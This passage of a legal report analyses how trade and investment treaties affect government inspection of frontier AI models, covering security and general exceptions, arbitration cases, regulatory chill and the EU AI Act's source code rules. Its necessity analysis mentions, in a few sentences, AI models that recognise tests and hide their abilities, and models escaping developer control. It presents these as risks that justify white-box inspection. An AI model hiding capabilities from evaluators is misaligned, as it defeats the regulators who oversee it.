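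Once the panel had found an emergency, Russia had little left to prove. A member may generally define its own essential security interests, as long as it does so in good faith and explains what they are. The explanation must be more detailed the further the emergency is from war. The panel then considered only whether the restrictions were so remote from the emergency that they could not plausibly protect those interests. It found that they were not so remote, and Russia won without having to show that a milder measure would have failed.

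Saudi Arabia won only in part the following year. It had cut all ties with Qatar in 2017, and a pirate channel called beoutQ was broadcasting a Qatari company's sports coverage. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that keeping the Qatari company from hiring Saudi lawyers was plausibly connected to it. But the panel found no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates and the country's security.

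The United States lost two cases in December 2022 because the panels found no emergency. It had imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, partly because of global excess production. It had also required goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China" after Beijing tightened its control of the city. In the labelling case, the panel said an emergency meant a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. The United States appealed both rulings to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear them, so neither has taken legal effect.

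The United States rejects this kind of review altogether. In the Russian case, it argued that the words "which it considers" apply to the whole clause, that no legal standard exists for judging a state's view of its own security, and that such disputes are "non-justiciable", meaning unsuitable for a ruling. The panel found some contrary evidence in the records of the 1947 negotiations, where an American delegate warned that an exception for any measure related to security would "permit anything under the sun".

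This history would be awkward for both sides if the United States challenged the AI Act at the WTO and the EU invoked the security exception. The United States would have to explain why the EU could not judge its own security. The EU told the Russia panel that panels should review whether an emergency exists and whether the state had reasonable alternatives. Their earlier arguments don't legally bind them, but each side would certainly quote the other's.

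### Accidents, cyberattacks and weapons

Routine safety inspection is a poor fit for the WTO list. Country A inspects every large model before release, regardless of its foreign relations, and most of the developers come from countries it is on good terms with. A disaster caused by a design fault, or a model escaping its developer's control, might be a national emergency, but not necessarily an emergency in *international relations*. A panel would also be reluctant to treat a permanent law as action taken "in time of" an emergency.

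Country A's case is easier to make for cyberattacks if another state is behind them. Suppose a hostile government uses F's model to attack Country A's power grid, and the two countries expel each other's diplomats. Country A could then plausibly say it needs to inspect models with strong hacking abilities, and a panel would not look for a milder alternative. The security exception also has no general ban on discrimination, so Country A could inspect only the hostile state's developers. The justification would weaken as relations recovered, and a law that stayed in force long afterwards would need another justification. Criminals who use a model for fraud or ransomware would not create an emergency between states.

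Weapons risks might fit one of the other situations on the list. A test of whether a model helps people enrich uranium arguably relates to nuclear materials, although the panel in the Russian case read "relating to" as requiring a close and genuine connection between the measure and its aim. The nuclear wording would justify that test but not the rest of the inspection. The wording on military supplies might cover a model that F sells to an army. It is a poor fit for a chatbot that might tell a terrorist how to grow a pathogen, because nobody is providing arms or supplying an army.

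Country A might have a stronger argument under the paragraph on UN duties. In Resolution 1540 (2004), the Security Council required all states to adopt and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other non-state groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Country A could say that testing models for weapons assistance carries out this duty. F's home state would answer that the resolution does not mention software inspections and that nearly every state complies without them. A panel could review this argument fully, because that paragraph lacks the words "which it considers". The argument is reasonable but untested, and it would not support inspections for loss of control.

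### Broader clauses in the CPTPP and USMCA

Article 29.2 of the CPTPP and Article 32.2 of the USMCA each let a party apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its own essential security interests. Neither article limits this to listed situations, so Country A's inspections would not need to relate to an emergency, nuclear material or the military. Both exceptions apply to the whole agreement, including the source code clause, the ban on forced local storage and the investment chapter.

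Routine inspection could qualify if it protects an *essential* security interest. The panel in the Russian case described such interests as protecting a state's territory and people from external threats, and maintaining law and public order internally. Keeping a model from helping someone make a biological weapon clearly fits that description. So does preventing a model from attacking computer networks without human direction, since the harm to the public is much the same as if a person had ordered the attack. Checking whether a chatbot gives bad financial advice does not fit the description.

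It is less certain how far a panel could review Country A's decision. Du explains in *Huawei Strikes Back* (2022) that a state relying on a self-judging clause must still act in good faith under the Vienna Convention, though some scholars object that the good-faith test is ambiguous and lets tribunals restrict sovereign states. When he wrote, no investment tribunal had ruled on such a clause. A panel would probably apply something like the plausibility test from the Russian case, which Country A should pass easily unless its ministers had admitted wanting to help a local developer.

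A footnote to the security exception in the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea provides that a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" once a state invokes it. The CPTPP and the USMCA have no such footnote, which is some evidence that their parties left room for limited review.

| Treaty | Only in listed situations? | Who decides whether the measure is necessary? | Can the state use it against an investor's claim? |
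|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreements | Yes | The state, if the measure is plausible | No, only governments bring cases |
| EU agreements with the UK and Japan | Yes, much like the WTO's | The state, probably within similar limits | No, investors cannot arbitrate |
| CPTPP and USMCA | No | The state, probably subject to good faith | Yes |
| US-South Korea | No | The state | Yes |
| Germany-India (1995) | No | The tribunal | Yes |
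| Mauritius-India (1998) | No | Nobody, since the measure need only be "directed to" security | Yes |

Invoking a broad security exception can strain diplomatic relations. Australia could probably use Article 29.2 to justify inspecting a Japanese developer's source code, but it would have to tell a close ally that one of its companies might threaten Australia's essential security. South Korea has an even stronger clause to use against Coupang's American shareholders, but it would have to argue that a data breach at an online retailer concerned its essential security. Governments may also worry that if they count routine software inspection as security, other countries could use the same argument to justify inspections that are really meant to obtain technology.

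### Two answers to one satellite contract

Many older investment treaties have no security exception, and some that have one let the tribunal decide whether it applies. Du finds that tribunals have generally accepted that a threat does not have to be military. Several American investors sued Argentina over emergency measures during its economic crisis in the early 2000s. All the tribunals agreed that an economic collapse could affect essential security, but three ruled against Argentina because they thought the crisis had not threatened the country's existence. Two others accepted its defence. A government worried about losing control of AI could rely on the principle that a threat need not be military, but it would be describing a future danger, while Argentina was already in a crisis.

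Two cases against India were closer to technology regulation. Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, had a contract to lease satellite spectrum from Antrix, a state-owned company. In 2011 the government had the contract annulled, saying it needed the spectrum for the armed forces, paramilitary forces and other public uses. Devas's Mauritian shareholders brought a claim under the Mauritius-India treaty, and Deutsche Telekom, another shareholder, brought one under the Germany-India treaty.

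Both tribunals gave India wide discretion over its military needs, even though it faced no imminent threat. Neither accepted that the other planned uses, such as train tracking, disaster warnings, crop forecasts and telemedicine, were essential security interests. Du doubts that the line is so clear, because responding to a disaster might well be a matter of security. His doubt matters for AI because, on the tribunals' reasoning, inspections to stop hostile use of a model look like defence, while inspections to prevent accidents look more like disaster warnings.

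The two tribunals then reached different results, partly because the treaties were worded differently. In *CC/Devas v. India*, the majority attributed 60% of the annulment to security and reduced the damages accordingly, as White & Case explain. In *Deutsche Telekom v. India*, the tribunal rejected the security defence completely. The Mauritian treaty, which applied in *CC/Devas*, protected action "directed to" essential security, whereas the German treaty required India to show that the annulment was "necessary".

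The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal held that a measure was "necessary" only if it was aimed principally at protecting essential security and was required for that purpose, considering any reasonable alternatives that conflicted less with the treaty. India's annulment failed both tests. Four years later, officials were still debating how to use the spectrum, and nothing guaranteed that the armed forces would get it. The tribunal also thought that less restrictive options were clearly available.

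Country A's escrow law has the same weakness. Its government wants copies of the weights, but the law does not specify who holds the key or when anyone may use the copies. If they sat unused for four years while officials argued about their purpose, F would compare them to the Indian spectrum. White-box inspections would be easier to defend because inspectors would start using their access before the first release.

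The *CC/Devas* approach could also reduce the compensation a state owes when its law has several aims. If a tribunal attributed 60% of Country A's delay of F's model to security and the rest to consumer protection, the $18 million award in the earlier example would fall to $7.2 million. But it is hard to see how a tribunal could divide one inspection into percentages. The split made more sense for spectrum, which India could physically divide between military and civilian users.

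### Deference to Canada, and Huawei's claim against Sweden

A security concern can help a state's defence even when the state does not rely on an exception. Global Telecom, an Egyptian company, had invested in a Canadian mobile operator through non-voting shares and wanted to convert them into voting shares. Canada reviewed the plan on national security grounds and did not allow it. Du reports that Global Telecom called the review arbitrary, baseless and opaque. In *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020), the tribunal showed Canada considerable deference and rejected the claim. But the case concerned one company's control of a telecoms network, and a tribunal might expect more explanation for a general law that covers developers from friendly countries.

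*Huawei v. Sweden* should show how much deference a state gets under a treaty that has no security exception. In 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred companies from using Huawei equipment in the new 5G network and required them to remove it from older networks by 2025. Huawei brought a claim in January 2022 under the 1982 treaty between China and Sweden, alleging discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation. UNCTAD's *Sweden* puts the claim at 5.2 billion kronor ($569 million).

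Sweden objected that the treaty does not protect indirect investments, since Huawei owns its Swedish business through a Dutch subsidiary. In ICSID's *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. v. Kingdom of Sweden, Procedural Order No. 3* (2023), the tribunal refused to decide part of the case first, so Sweden had to defend all of it at once. The parties also disagree about whether Sweden's ban was consistent with EU guidance on 5G security, according to *Procedural Order No. 6* in the same case. Huawei calls the ban arbitrary and disproportionate.

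According to ICSID's *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. v. Kingdom of Sweden, Procedural Order No. 8* (2024), the tribunal heard the case in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024, and the last submissions on costs were due in June 2025. No award appears to have been made public since. Du expected Huawei to have difficulty winning. A win for Huawei would worry governments that want to exclude a particular foreign developer, but it would matter less for Country A's law, which applies to everyone and lets F sell its model after the inspection.

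A state may also owe compensation under its own law for a security measure, even if no one brings a treaty claim. In June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to pay the network operator TDC NET about $12 million for making the company remove Huawei equipment (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*).

### Necessity under customary law

If a treaty has no suitable exception, a state can plead *necessity* under customary international law. The conditions are much harder to meet than those of most treaty exceptions. The measure must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state. A state that contributed substantially to the danger cannot use the defence. Some early tribunals in cases against Argentina treated this test and the treaty exception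 as the same, but later tribunals have separated them.

Country A could not justify a routine inspection this way, because an unreleased model that has shown no sign of danger does not threaten imminent harm. An order to shut down a model that was attacking hospitals might qualify. Even then, Country A might have to compensate F, since the international rules on the defence do not settle whether compensation is owed.

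### Public order, health and enforcement

General exceptions fit safety inspection better than security exceptions do because they do not depend on relations between states. Article XIV of the GATS, the WTO's agreement on services, covers measures necessary to maintain public order, to protect human life or health, or to make companies comply with other laws that are consistent with the agreement. The CPTPP and the USMCA apply the same exceptions to their digital trade chapters, so these exceptions could excuse a breach of a source code clause even if the clause's own exceptions did not cover the inspection.

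Country A can easily connect its law to one of these aims. A footnote allows the public order aim only if there is "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A model that could help cause an epidemic or disable a power grid would pose such a threat. The enforcement aim would also cover inspections used to enforce a ban on models that help people make biological weapons. Developer F's home state would find it difficult to dispute the aim, so it would concentrate on whether the inspections were necessary.

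These exceptions do not apply to every WTO agreement. TRIPS has a security exception but no general exception, so Country A could not justify a breach of the trade-secret rule on public-health grounds. This should rarely matter, because confidential inspection probably does not breach the rule. The agreement on technical barriers to trade also has no general exception, but its own tests take legitimate aims into account.

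### How the necessity test works

The leading case on services is the online gambling dispute that the United States lost to Antigua. The American government said it had banned remote betting to prevent money laundering, fraud, organised crime and gambling by children. The first panel accepted these as matters of public morals and public order, but ruled that the ban was not necessary, because the United States had not first tried to negotiate a solution with Antigua.

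The Appellate Body reversed that part in 2005 because negotiation, whose result is uncertain, was not an alternative to the ban. A panel weighs much the same factors as it does for product standards, but here the state has to make the initial case for its measure. It doesn't have to address every possible alternative in advance, but it must explain why those the complainant proposes would not work.

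An alternative fails if it exists only in theory, would impose an undue burden on the state, or would not provide the protection the state has chosen. The last condition helps a cautious government. If Country A decides that no released model may give serious help with biological weapons, an alternative that would catch only most such models fails.

Scientific disagreement about AI risk does not defeat the defence. When the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos in 2001, it said that a state may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion. In a 2007 dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, it accepted that a state could use reasoning supported by evidence to show that a measure would contribute to its goal, without waiting for results. Country A still needs evidence, and much of the case about loss of control depends on tests and forecasts, whereas the harms from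 asbestos were well established.

### Would testing without access to the weights be enough?

F's home state would probably propose black-box testing, as it would for robots. Such testing restricts trade less because it reveals less, and inspectors could start as soon as they had an account. F could make the proposal more attractive by supplying a version of its model without the usual refusals and letting inspectors retrain it through an interface that hides the weights.

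Country A would again answer that a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do. F would reply that methods for reading a model's activations are immature, and that Country A cannot call white-box access necessary if its inspectors cannot interpret what they see. This reply has some force, but Country A needs only to show that white-box access makes a material contribution. A second source of evidence, even an imperfect one, is valuable when test results may be misleading.

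A better alternative for F would be white-box access that F controls. The inspectors would choose the experiments, F's engineers would run them on F's machines, and the inspectors would receive the results. Country A would have to explain why this was insufficient. It could say that a company has an obvious reason to alter the results, so inspectors need to run some experiments themselves or check the equipment. A panel would probably accept this argument, but it might not accept unlimited access.

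| Country A's demand | What F might offer instead | Would it protect Country A as well? |
|---|---|---|
| White-box access to the model | Questions and answers through an interface | Probably not, if models can recognise tests |
| White-box access to the model | Experiments that F runs for the inspectors | Possibly, if inspectors can check F's work |
| Reading the inference code | A tool that displays the model's internals but hides the code | Probably, unless inspectors suspect tampering |
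| A copy of the weights with a local custodian | A sealed copy on F's premises | Probably, except in a bankruptcy or if F refuses access |
| Quarterly compute reports | A report when a training run passes the threshold | Only partly, because it would not show how models are used |

White-box access therefore has a good chance of passing the necessity test, provided that Country A asks for no more than its inspectors can use. Escrow is unlikely to pass, because F could keep a sealed copy itself. If F refused to open it in a crisis, Country A could fine F's local subsidiary or suspend sales. Those powers would not help against a bankrupt company, so a law requiring escrow only from developers in serious financial difficulty would be easier to justify.

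Mitchell, Let and Tang (2023) argue in *AI Regulation and the Protection of Source Code* that governments should limit compulsory disclosure to high-risk cases. This limit fits the necessity test well. Demanding the code of a shopping assistant contributes little to public safety, and a panel could fairly ask why the government could not question the company instead. The limit also leaves fewer companies with a reason to complain.

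It may be impossible to know whether a frontier model is high-risk before inspecting it. If inspectors could look inside a model only after a black-box test had revealed a danger, a model that hid its abilities during the test would avoid the inspection meant to detect them. A threshold based on general capability or training compute avoids this problem, because neither depends on how the model behaves during a safety test. Country A already has a compute threshold, so its law arguably follows Mitchell et al.'s advice on white-box access. But inspectors can usually do their main experiments without source code, so Country A could reasonably wait for a specific sign of tampering or deception before demanding it.

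### The bar on arbitrary discrimination

Even a necessary measure must satisfy the opening words of Article XIV, which forbid a state from applying it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where similar conditions exist, or that disguises a restriction on trade. The United States lost the gambling case on this test. The Appellate Body accepted that the bans were necessary, but the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to foreign and domestic companies, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

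Country A could lose in the same way if it exempted a state-funded developer with models as capable as F's, or if it accepted some foreign regulators' inspections without giving other countries a fair chance to qualify.

Suppose Country A inspects F's hosted model for 30 days but does nothing about an equally capable model that anyone can download because its developer has published the weights abroad. F would argue that Country A tolerates the same danger from a different source. Country A could answer that it has no practical way to inspect a developer that does no business in the country, and that partial protection is better than none. That answer is reasonable for a foreign developer beyond its reach, but it would not excuse Country A if a domestic company had published the weights and the regulator had left it alone.

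### Why these exceptions may not help against investors

The general exceptions in the CPTPP and the USMCA do not cover the investment chapters. Country A could win a dispute with F's home state over the source code clause by proving that its inspections protect public health, but it could not use the same exception against an investment claim by F's shareholders. Against that claim, it would have to rely on the wording of the investment rules, the police powers doctrine or the security exception. Each investment chapter contains an article affirming the right to regulate for health and the environment, but the article adds little because it protects only measures "otherwise consistent with" the chapter.

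Some other investment treaties do have general exceptions modelled on the WTO's, including many of Canada's. Even these may not save a state from paying compensation. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), a Canadian company challenged Colombia's restrictions on mining in high-altitude wetlands. The treaty had an exception for environmental measures, and both Colombia and Canada argued that a state that met its conditions would owe no compensation. Most of the tribunal decided instead that the exception allowed Colombia to protect the wetlands but did not remove its duty to compensate the investor. The tribunal still awarded Eco Oro nothing in 2024, because the company had not proved its loss.

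Security exceptions usually have a stronger effect. Du explains that a state normally owes no compensation if it successfully invokes one, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Country A therefore has a financial reason to describe its inspections as a security measure when an investor sues, even if it would more naturally cite public health in a trade dispute. But if it has told a trade panel that the law mainly protects consumers from unreliable chatbots, an investment tribunal may not believe that the same law protects its essential security.

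## Have treaties deterred governments from regulating?

The exceptions help Country A only if it passes its law. Ministers who expect a treaty dispute may weaken, delay or drop the law before any tribunal hears the case. Treaties appear to have had this effect at times, mostly on details and timing. No government appears to have abandoned an inspection mandate for frontier AI because of a treaty. American tariff threats have deterred governments faster, though the clearest example concerns a digital tax.

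### What would count as evidence?

Suppose Country A's technology ministry deletes weight escrow from its draft bill a month after the trade ministry warned of a treaty claim. The deletion may be regulatory chill, but the technology ministry may also have learned that a secure vault would cost too much. An outsider would need to know whether the ministry would have kept escrow without the treaty. Internal files rarely show this, and governments rarely publish them.

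Even a government's admission that a treaty deterred it is hard to interpret. In 2020 Denmark decided to end oil and gas production by 2050, and its climate minister later said that an earlier date would have required paying companies very large sums in compensation. He knew how the government had reached its decision, but a minister criticized for choosing a late date also has a reason to blame a treaty.

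People also disagree about what counts as "chill". The term normally implies that a government gave up a legitimate rule. But if trade lawyers remove a provision that would have let officials pass F's training methods to a local rival, the treaty has worked as its parties intended.

The evidence researchers can look for depends on when regulatory chill occurs. If officials weaken a proposal before anyone has threatened a claim, the evidence is in drafts and memos. Once a company has filed a claim, researchers can check whether the state later changed the disputed rule. A claim against one state may also discourage others, in which case researchers can check whether those states delayed adopting similar laws.

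### Source code access in the EU AI Act

In the case closest to frontier AI inspection, officials apparently narrowed a law while they were still drafting it. Bertuzzi (2023), in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, reported in the news outlet Euractiv that a digital trade agreement had restricted public authorities' and external auditors' access to source code under the AI Act. He relied on internal Commission documents showing that the trade department had sent the digital policy department several requests about the draft. Kristina Irion, the law professor who wrote *Algorithms Off-limits*, had obtained the documents under the EU's freedom of information rules, probably through *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (2022), her request for the trade department's papers on source code, algorithms and AI since 2017.

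Auffret (2023), in *Civil society proposals to reconcile trade rules*, identifies the agreement as the EU's deal with the United Kingdom. In her account, the drafters first wanted to give authorities and independent auditors broad access to the source code of high-risk systems, then narrowed that access to comply with the deal. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, not frontier models as such.

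The EU and the United Kingdom concluded their trade agreement in December 2020. On 26 January 2021, Irion told members of the European Parliament and the Commission that the EU's position on source code limited its ability to regulate AI, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021). The Commission therefore knew about the possible conflict before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

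These accounts are less independent than they seem. Jones and colleagues, who include Irion, state as a fact that the EU had to reduce its ambitions, but they cite Bertuzzi's article. Auffret cites no documents. All three accounts may therefore rest on the same documents.

The published versions of the Act show a second narrowing, which happened after the Commission had made its proposal.

| Version | What a regulator could demand | Under what conditions? |
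|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Source code | Access is necessary to check compliance, and the regulator gives reasons |
| Council position, December 2022 | Source code | The same, and tests and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | The trained model and its parameters | Access is necessary, and other reasonable means have failed |
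| Final Article 74, 2024 | Source code | The same as in the Council position |

Regulators kept their right to see source code, but they must now try reading the developer's documents and testing the system first. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added that condition 20 months after the Commission's proposal, so the trade department's requests during the original drafting cannot easily explain it.

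Private assessors lost more access. The 2021 proposal let *notified bodies*, the firms that certify some high-risk systems, see source code where necessary. The final Act instead gives them access to the trained model and its parameters, and only as a last resort. For a neural network, parameters include the weights, which source code clauses probably do not protect. The change came from Parliament, and no public evidence shows that Parliament had the EU-UK clause in mind, although the change could help avoid a conflict with it.

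The word "necessary" in the 2021 proposal may reflect trade advice, because the general exceptions in trade agreements use the same test. But the drafters may simply have copied the usual formula, since a 2019 EU regulation on product checks already let regulators access a product's embedded software only as far as they needed to assess compliance.

Industry lobbying is another alternative explanation. The software lobby BSA had argued that source code access would jeopardise trade secrets and require a very high level of technical understanding (Newman, 2024, *BSA Voices Concerns Over Source Code Access*). A government that accepted those arguments would have added much the same conditions without a treaty.

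Trade officials seem to have influenced the draft before April 2021, but the later, more visible limits probably also had other causes. It is hard to say how much the earlier change weakened inspection powers, because the 2021 proposal still gave both regulators and private assessors access to source code.

A later dispute over documents shows why cases like this are hard to study. In April 2023 an NGO asked for everything the Commission's trade department had sent or received about the AI Act since the Act was proposed. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access* (2024) records that the Commission found 14 documents and withheld two entirely and parts of two more. The Commission said that releasing them would expose a sensitive issue to countries with which the EU was negotiating digital trade rules. The NGO got wider access in September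 2024, after the Act had become law.

### Stronger powers over frontier models

If trade commitments deterred the EU in 2021, they did not have the same effect on its rules for frontier models. Negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models late, when the EU already had source code clauses with Japan and the United Kingdom. Article 92 still mentions source code, and its conditions are looser than Article 74's because the AI Office does not have to exhaust every test first.

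The Commission then interpreted that power broadly. In March, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that draft procedural rules covered source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission adopted the final rules in July and kept all three. The rules also let inspectors demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, and inspect and change a model's state while it runs. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

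Developers did win more time to answer preliminary findings. The March draft gave them at least 14 days, and the final version gives them 21. In April BSA objected to employee-level access and to the rule that lets the Commission make a developer switch off its logs, but the Commission kept both.

The EU may have felt free to do this because its source code clauses do not protect American companies. If so, the AI Act would be a poor guide to what Canada or Japan would do, since both have agreed to source code clauses with the United States.

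### Rules that states changed after a claim

In 1997 Canada banned imports of the petrol additive MMT. Its American manufacturer, Ethyl Corporation, brought a NAFTA claim, and in 1998 Canada lifted the ban and paid the company about $13 million. Critics of investment treaties have cited the case ever since, but the NAFTA claim was not Canada's only legal reason to lift the ban. Canada had also just lost a domestic dispute over it, which Alberta had brought under an agreement on trade between the provinces.

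Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2021), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, examined 809 known investment claims filed between 1987 and 2017 and identified a specific disputed regulation in 370. The others mostly concerned broken contracts, a state's failure to follow its own rules, or covert acts. By 2018, states had changed the regulation in the investor's favour in 87 of the 370 cases (24%).

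| How the case ended | Cases | State changed the rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor won | 113 | 37 | 33% |
| Settled | 45 | 17 | 38% |
| State won | 99 | 20 | 20% |
| Still pending | 113 | 13 | 12% |

A state that loses can keep its law, so even the 33% of losing states that dropped theirs need explaining. The 20 cases in which a state won and still dropped the rule are the most striking. A winning government owes nothing, so it may have dropped the rule for a reason unrelated to the award.

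The headline figure could be too high, because "abandoned" includes rules that lapsed or that a domestic court struck down. Expiry was the most common form of abandonment. Argentina's 2002 emergency law, which expired in 2018, alone led to 25 claims. If the figure counts all 25 as abandonments, leaving them out lowers it to about 18%. The figure could also be too low. Moehlecke and her co-authors could not establish what had happened to the regulation in 134 cases, and states changed about a third of the regulations whose fate was known. The researchers also missed any rule that a state changed during negotiations before the investor filed a claim. Their published counts add up to 401, not 370, so none of these percentages is exact.

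Some of the changes seem to have fixed problems in the law rather than weakened regulation. An Indian mining company sought $600 million from Indonesia because its permits overlapped with seven held by other firms. Indonesia then adopted criteria for resolving overlapping permits. This moved the law towards the investor's position, but few people would call it a loss for public regulation.

The larger problem is that the 24% has no baseline for comparison. Governments also amend and repeal rules that no investor has challenged, and without knowing how often, nobody can tell how much of the 24% the claims caused. Moehlecke and her co-authors accept that their results show correlation, not causation.

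Their explanation for the pattern does bear on AI. They argue that states yield most readily to companies that can disrupt trade in the parts and services that local firms depend on. If thousands of businesses in Country A have built their products on F's model, F has that power. It could threaten to withdraw the model as well as to sue, and officials might yield to the threat of withdrawal even if their lawyers weren't worried about a lawsuit. They also point out that threatening a claim costs a company almost nothing, so governments should not assume that every threat is serious.

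### Tobacco packaging

Tobacco regulation is the best test of whether a claim against one state deters others, because many governments were considering the same measures when Philip Morris sued Uruguay in 2010 and Australia in 2011.

Within months of the claim, Uruguay's government said it would relax the disputed rules. It changed its mind after Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to help with the case. This suggests that the cost of a defence can matter as much as the chance of losing, at least for a small country.

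New Zealand is the clearest example of regulatory chill across borders. In February 2013 its government decided to require plain packaging for tobacco but said it would wait for the legal challenges to Australia's law. The wait delayed the law by several years, but Parliament passed it in September 2016, nine months after the tribunal had dismissed Philip Morris's claim, and it took effect in 2018.

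Ireland and the United Kingdom both adopted plain packaging in March 2015, before the tribunal had ruled on the case against Australia. The British government had earlier paused its plans too, but said it wanted to see evidence of how the Australian law was working. The reason for such a delay is often hard to identify, because a government watching the first country to adopt a law may be waiting for the health results, the court results or both. More than twenty countries have now adopted plain packaging.

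Moehlecke's *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020) tested whether the Philip Morris cases affected tobacco rules in other countries. In their later paper, Moehlecke and colleagues cite it as evidence that regulatory chill is limited even where it would be most expected. That conclusion fits the history, but tobacco control had advantages that AI inspection lacks, including decades of medical evidence, a treaty of its own with more than 180 parties, and rich donors willing to pay for lawyers. A small country trying to be the first to require weight escrow would have none of these.

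The tobacco cases could also have reassured governments, because Australia and Uruguay won and later legislators could point to the rulings. If the first investment claim against an AI inspection law failed quickly, that failure might encourage other countries to copy the law.

### What officials say

Interviews can reveal decisions that never became public. For a study published in 2016, Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott interviewed dozens of current and former Canadian officials, mostly in Ontario, about how environmental proposals moved through government. They concluded that ministries had changed their decision-making to account for trade and investment claims, with trade officials and lawyers checking proposals for legal risk. The interviews are direct evidence of this vetting but weaker evidence that it stopped good rules, because officials can remember a warning without knowing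 whether it changed the outcome.

In a 2014 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, however, Christine Côté found little evidence that investment treaties had held back health, safety and environmental rules. The Canadian regulators she consulted rarely thought about investment claims.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A health or environment official who drafts a rule may know nothing about investment law, while a lawyer in another ministry reads the draft and asks for changes. As far as the documents show, this happened with the AI Act, where the requests for changes came from the trade department rather than the officials in charge of AI. Anyone who interviewed only Country A's AI regulators could easily conclude that treaties had no influence.

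Vetting can improve a law as well as harm it, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside because in both cases a ministry changes its draft on legal advice. A trade lawyer could make Country A's law better by insisting on rules against leaks or on evidence for a compute threshold, but could also make it worse by removing white-box access because of a remote risk.

### Is there "no credible evidence"?

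In the USMCA review, the technology industry group CCIA replied that there is no credible evidence of digital trade rules constraining reasonable laws. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, write of "mounting evidence" that source code clauses impede effective AI governance.

Both overstate their case. CCIA is right that no panel has ruled against a safety inspection and that nobody has identified a major AI law that a trade agreement prevented. But its statement concerns American law, which demands source code less often than EU law does, and doesn't address Canada or Mexico. Its claim is also hard to reconcile with the US government's decision in 2023 to withdraw support for source code clauses. If those clauses constrain nothing, the government didn't need to avoid them to keep its freedom to regulate. Its concern about the clauses led it to reject them rather than give up regulation.

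Industry requests suggest that companies expect the rules to have some effect. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* (2025), a critical review of industry comments, finds that technology companies want to extend the agreement's digital rules in ways that would further restrict AI regulation. Public Citizen campaigns against such rules, so its description is not neutral, but CCIA did propose a ban on compulsory disclosure of model weights.

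Much of the "mounting evidence" consists of legal predictions. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the EU's digital trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea could undermine enforcement of its digital laws. Tech Policy Press argues that the source code clause in the EU-India agreement, whose text came out in February 2026, may leave Indian regulators without the power to audit algorithms proactively. These are serious readings of the texts, but they do not show that any government has held back from regulating. The AI Act remains the only documented example involving AI and a source code clause, and there the wording changed but the mandate stayed.

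### Tariff threats

A company or government making a treaty claim needs a legal argument, and the case takes years. A president can threaten tariffs without a legal argument or a long case, so even a law that complies with every treaty can draw a tariff threat.

The United States opposed Canada's digital services tax first through a trade treaty and then with a tariff threat, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two methods. The tax took 3% of certain revenue from large digital companies, most of them American, and applied retroactively from 2022. In August 2024 the Biden administration requested formal consultations under the USMCA, the first step towards a dispute panel. Canada kept the tax. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks and said he would soon announce new tariffs on Canadian goods. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, Canada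 said it would repeal the tax.

Canada kept its digital services tax through ten months of treaty procedure but gave it up after two days of tariff pressure. The comparison is imperfect because the United States never took the case to a panel, and Canada might have backed down if it had lost there. Few countries are as vulnerable to tariffs as Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. The United Kingdom kept its digital services tax when it made a trade deal with Trump in May 2025.

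The episode resembles India's and China's retreats over source code years earlier, when diplomatic and commercial pressure did the work of a treaty.

The EU has given way on some digital rules. In its August 2025 framework with the United States, it confirmed that it would not introduce network fees, which would have made large American platforms pay towards telecom networks (Euronews, 2025). It also agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The promise on fees is a clear case of a government agreeing in writing not to pass a law, although many people in Europe also opposed the fees. The European Parliament approved the wider deal by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026. *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (Stan, 2026) points out that the vote left open whether the EU's main laws on digital platforms would survive American pressure.

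The AI Act came under the same pressure. Fortune reported in March 2025 that lawmakers who had helped write it feared the Commission would weaken its rules for general-purpose models to please American companies and the Trump administration. A month later, according to Bertuzzi (2025), the US government formally asked the Commission to pause the Act, or at least to rewrite the accompanying code of practice with stronger protection for trade secrets. In August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. The Commission still refused to pause the Act (Newswav, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*).

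In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. The Council gave final approval to the simplified rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Regulators have little to enforce with the source code power in Article 74 until the postponed duties apply.

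Sources disagree about whether American pressure caused the delay. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) attributes it to worries about implementation and European competitiveness. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* accepts that the system was not ready, since governments had appointed few of the bodies meant to certify products, and certification could take nine to 24 months. It argues that this was not the only cause, because the American commerce secretary had linked tariff relief to changes in digital rules, and notes that some pressure also came from inside Europe. The lack of certifiers would probably have forced some delay anyway, but American pressure may have made it easier to agree on a long one.

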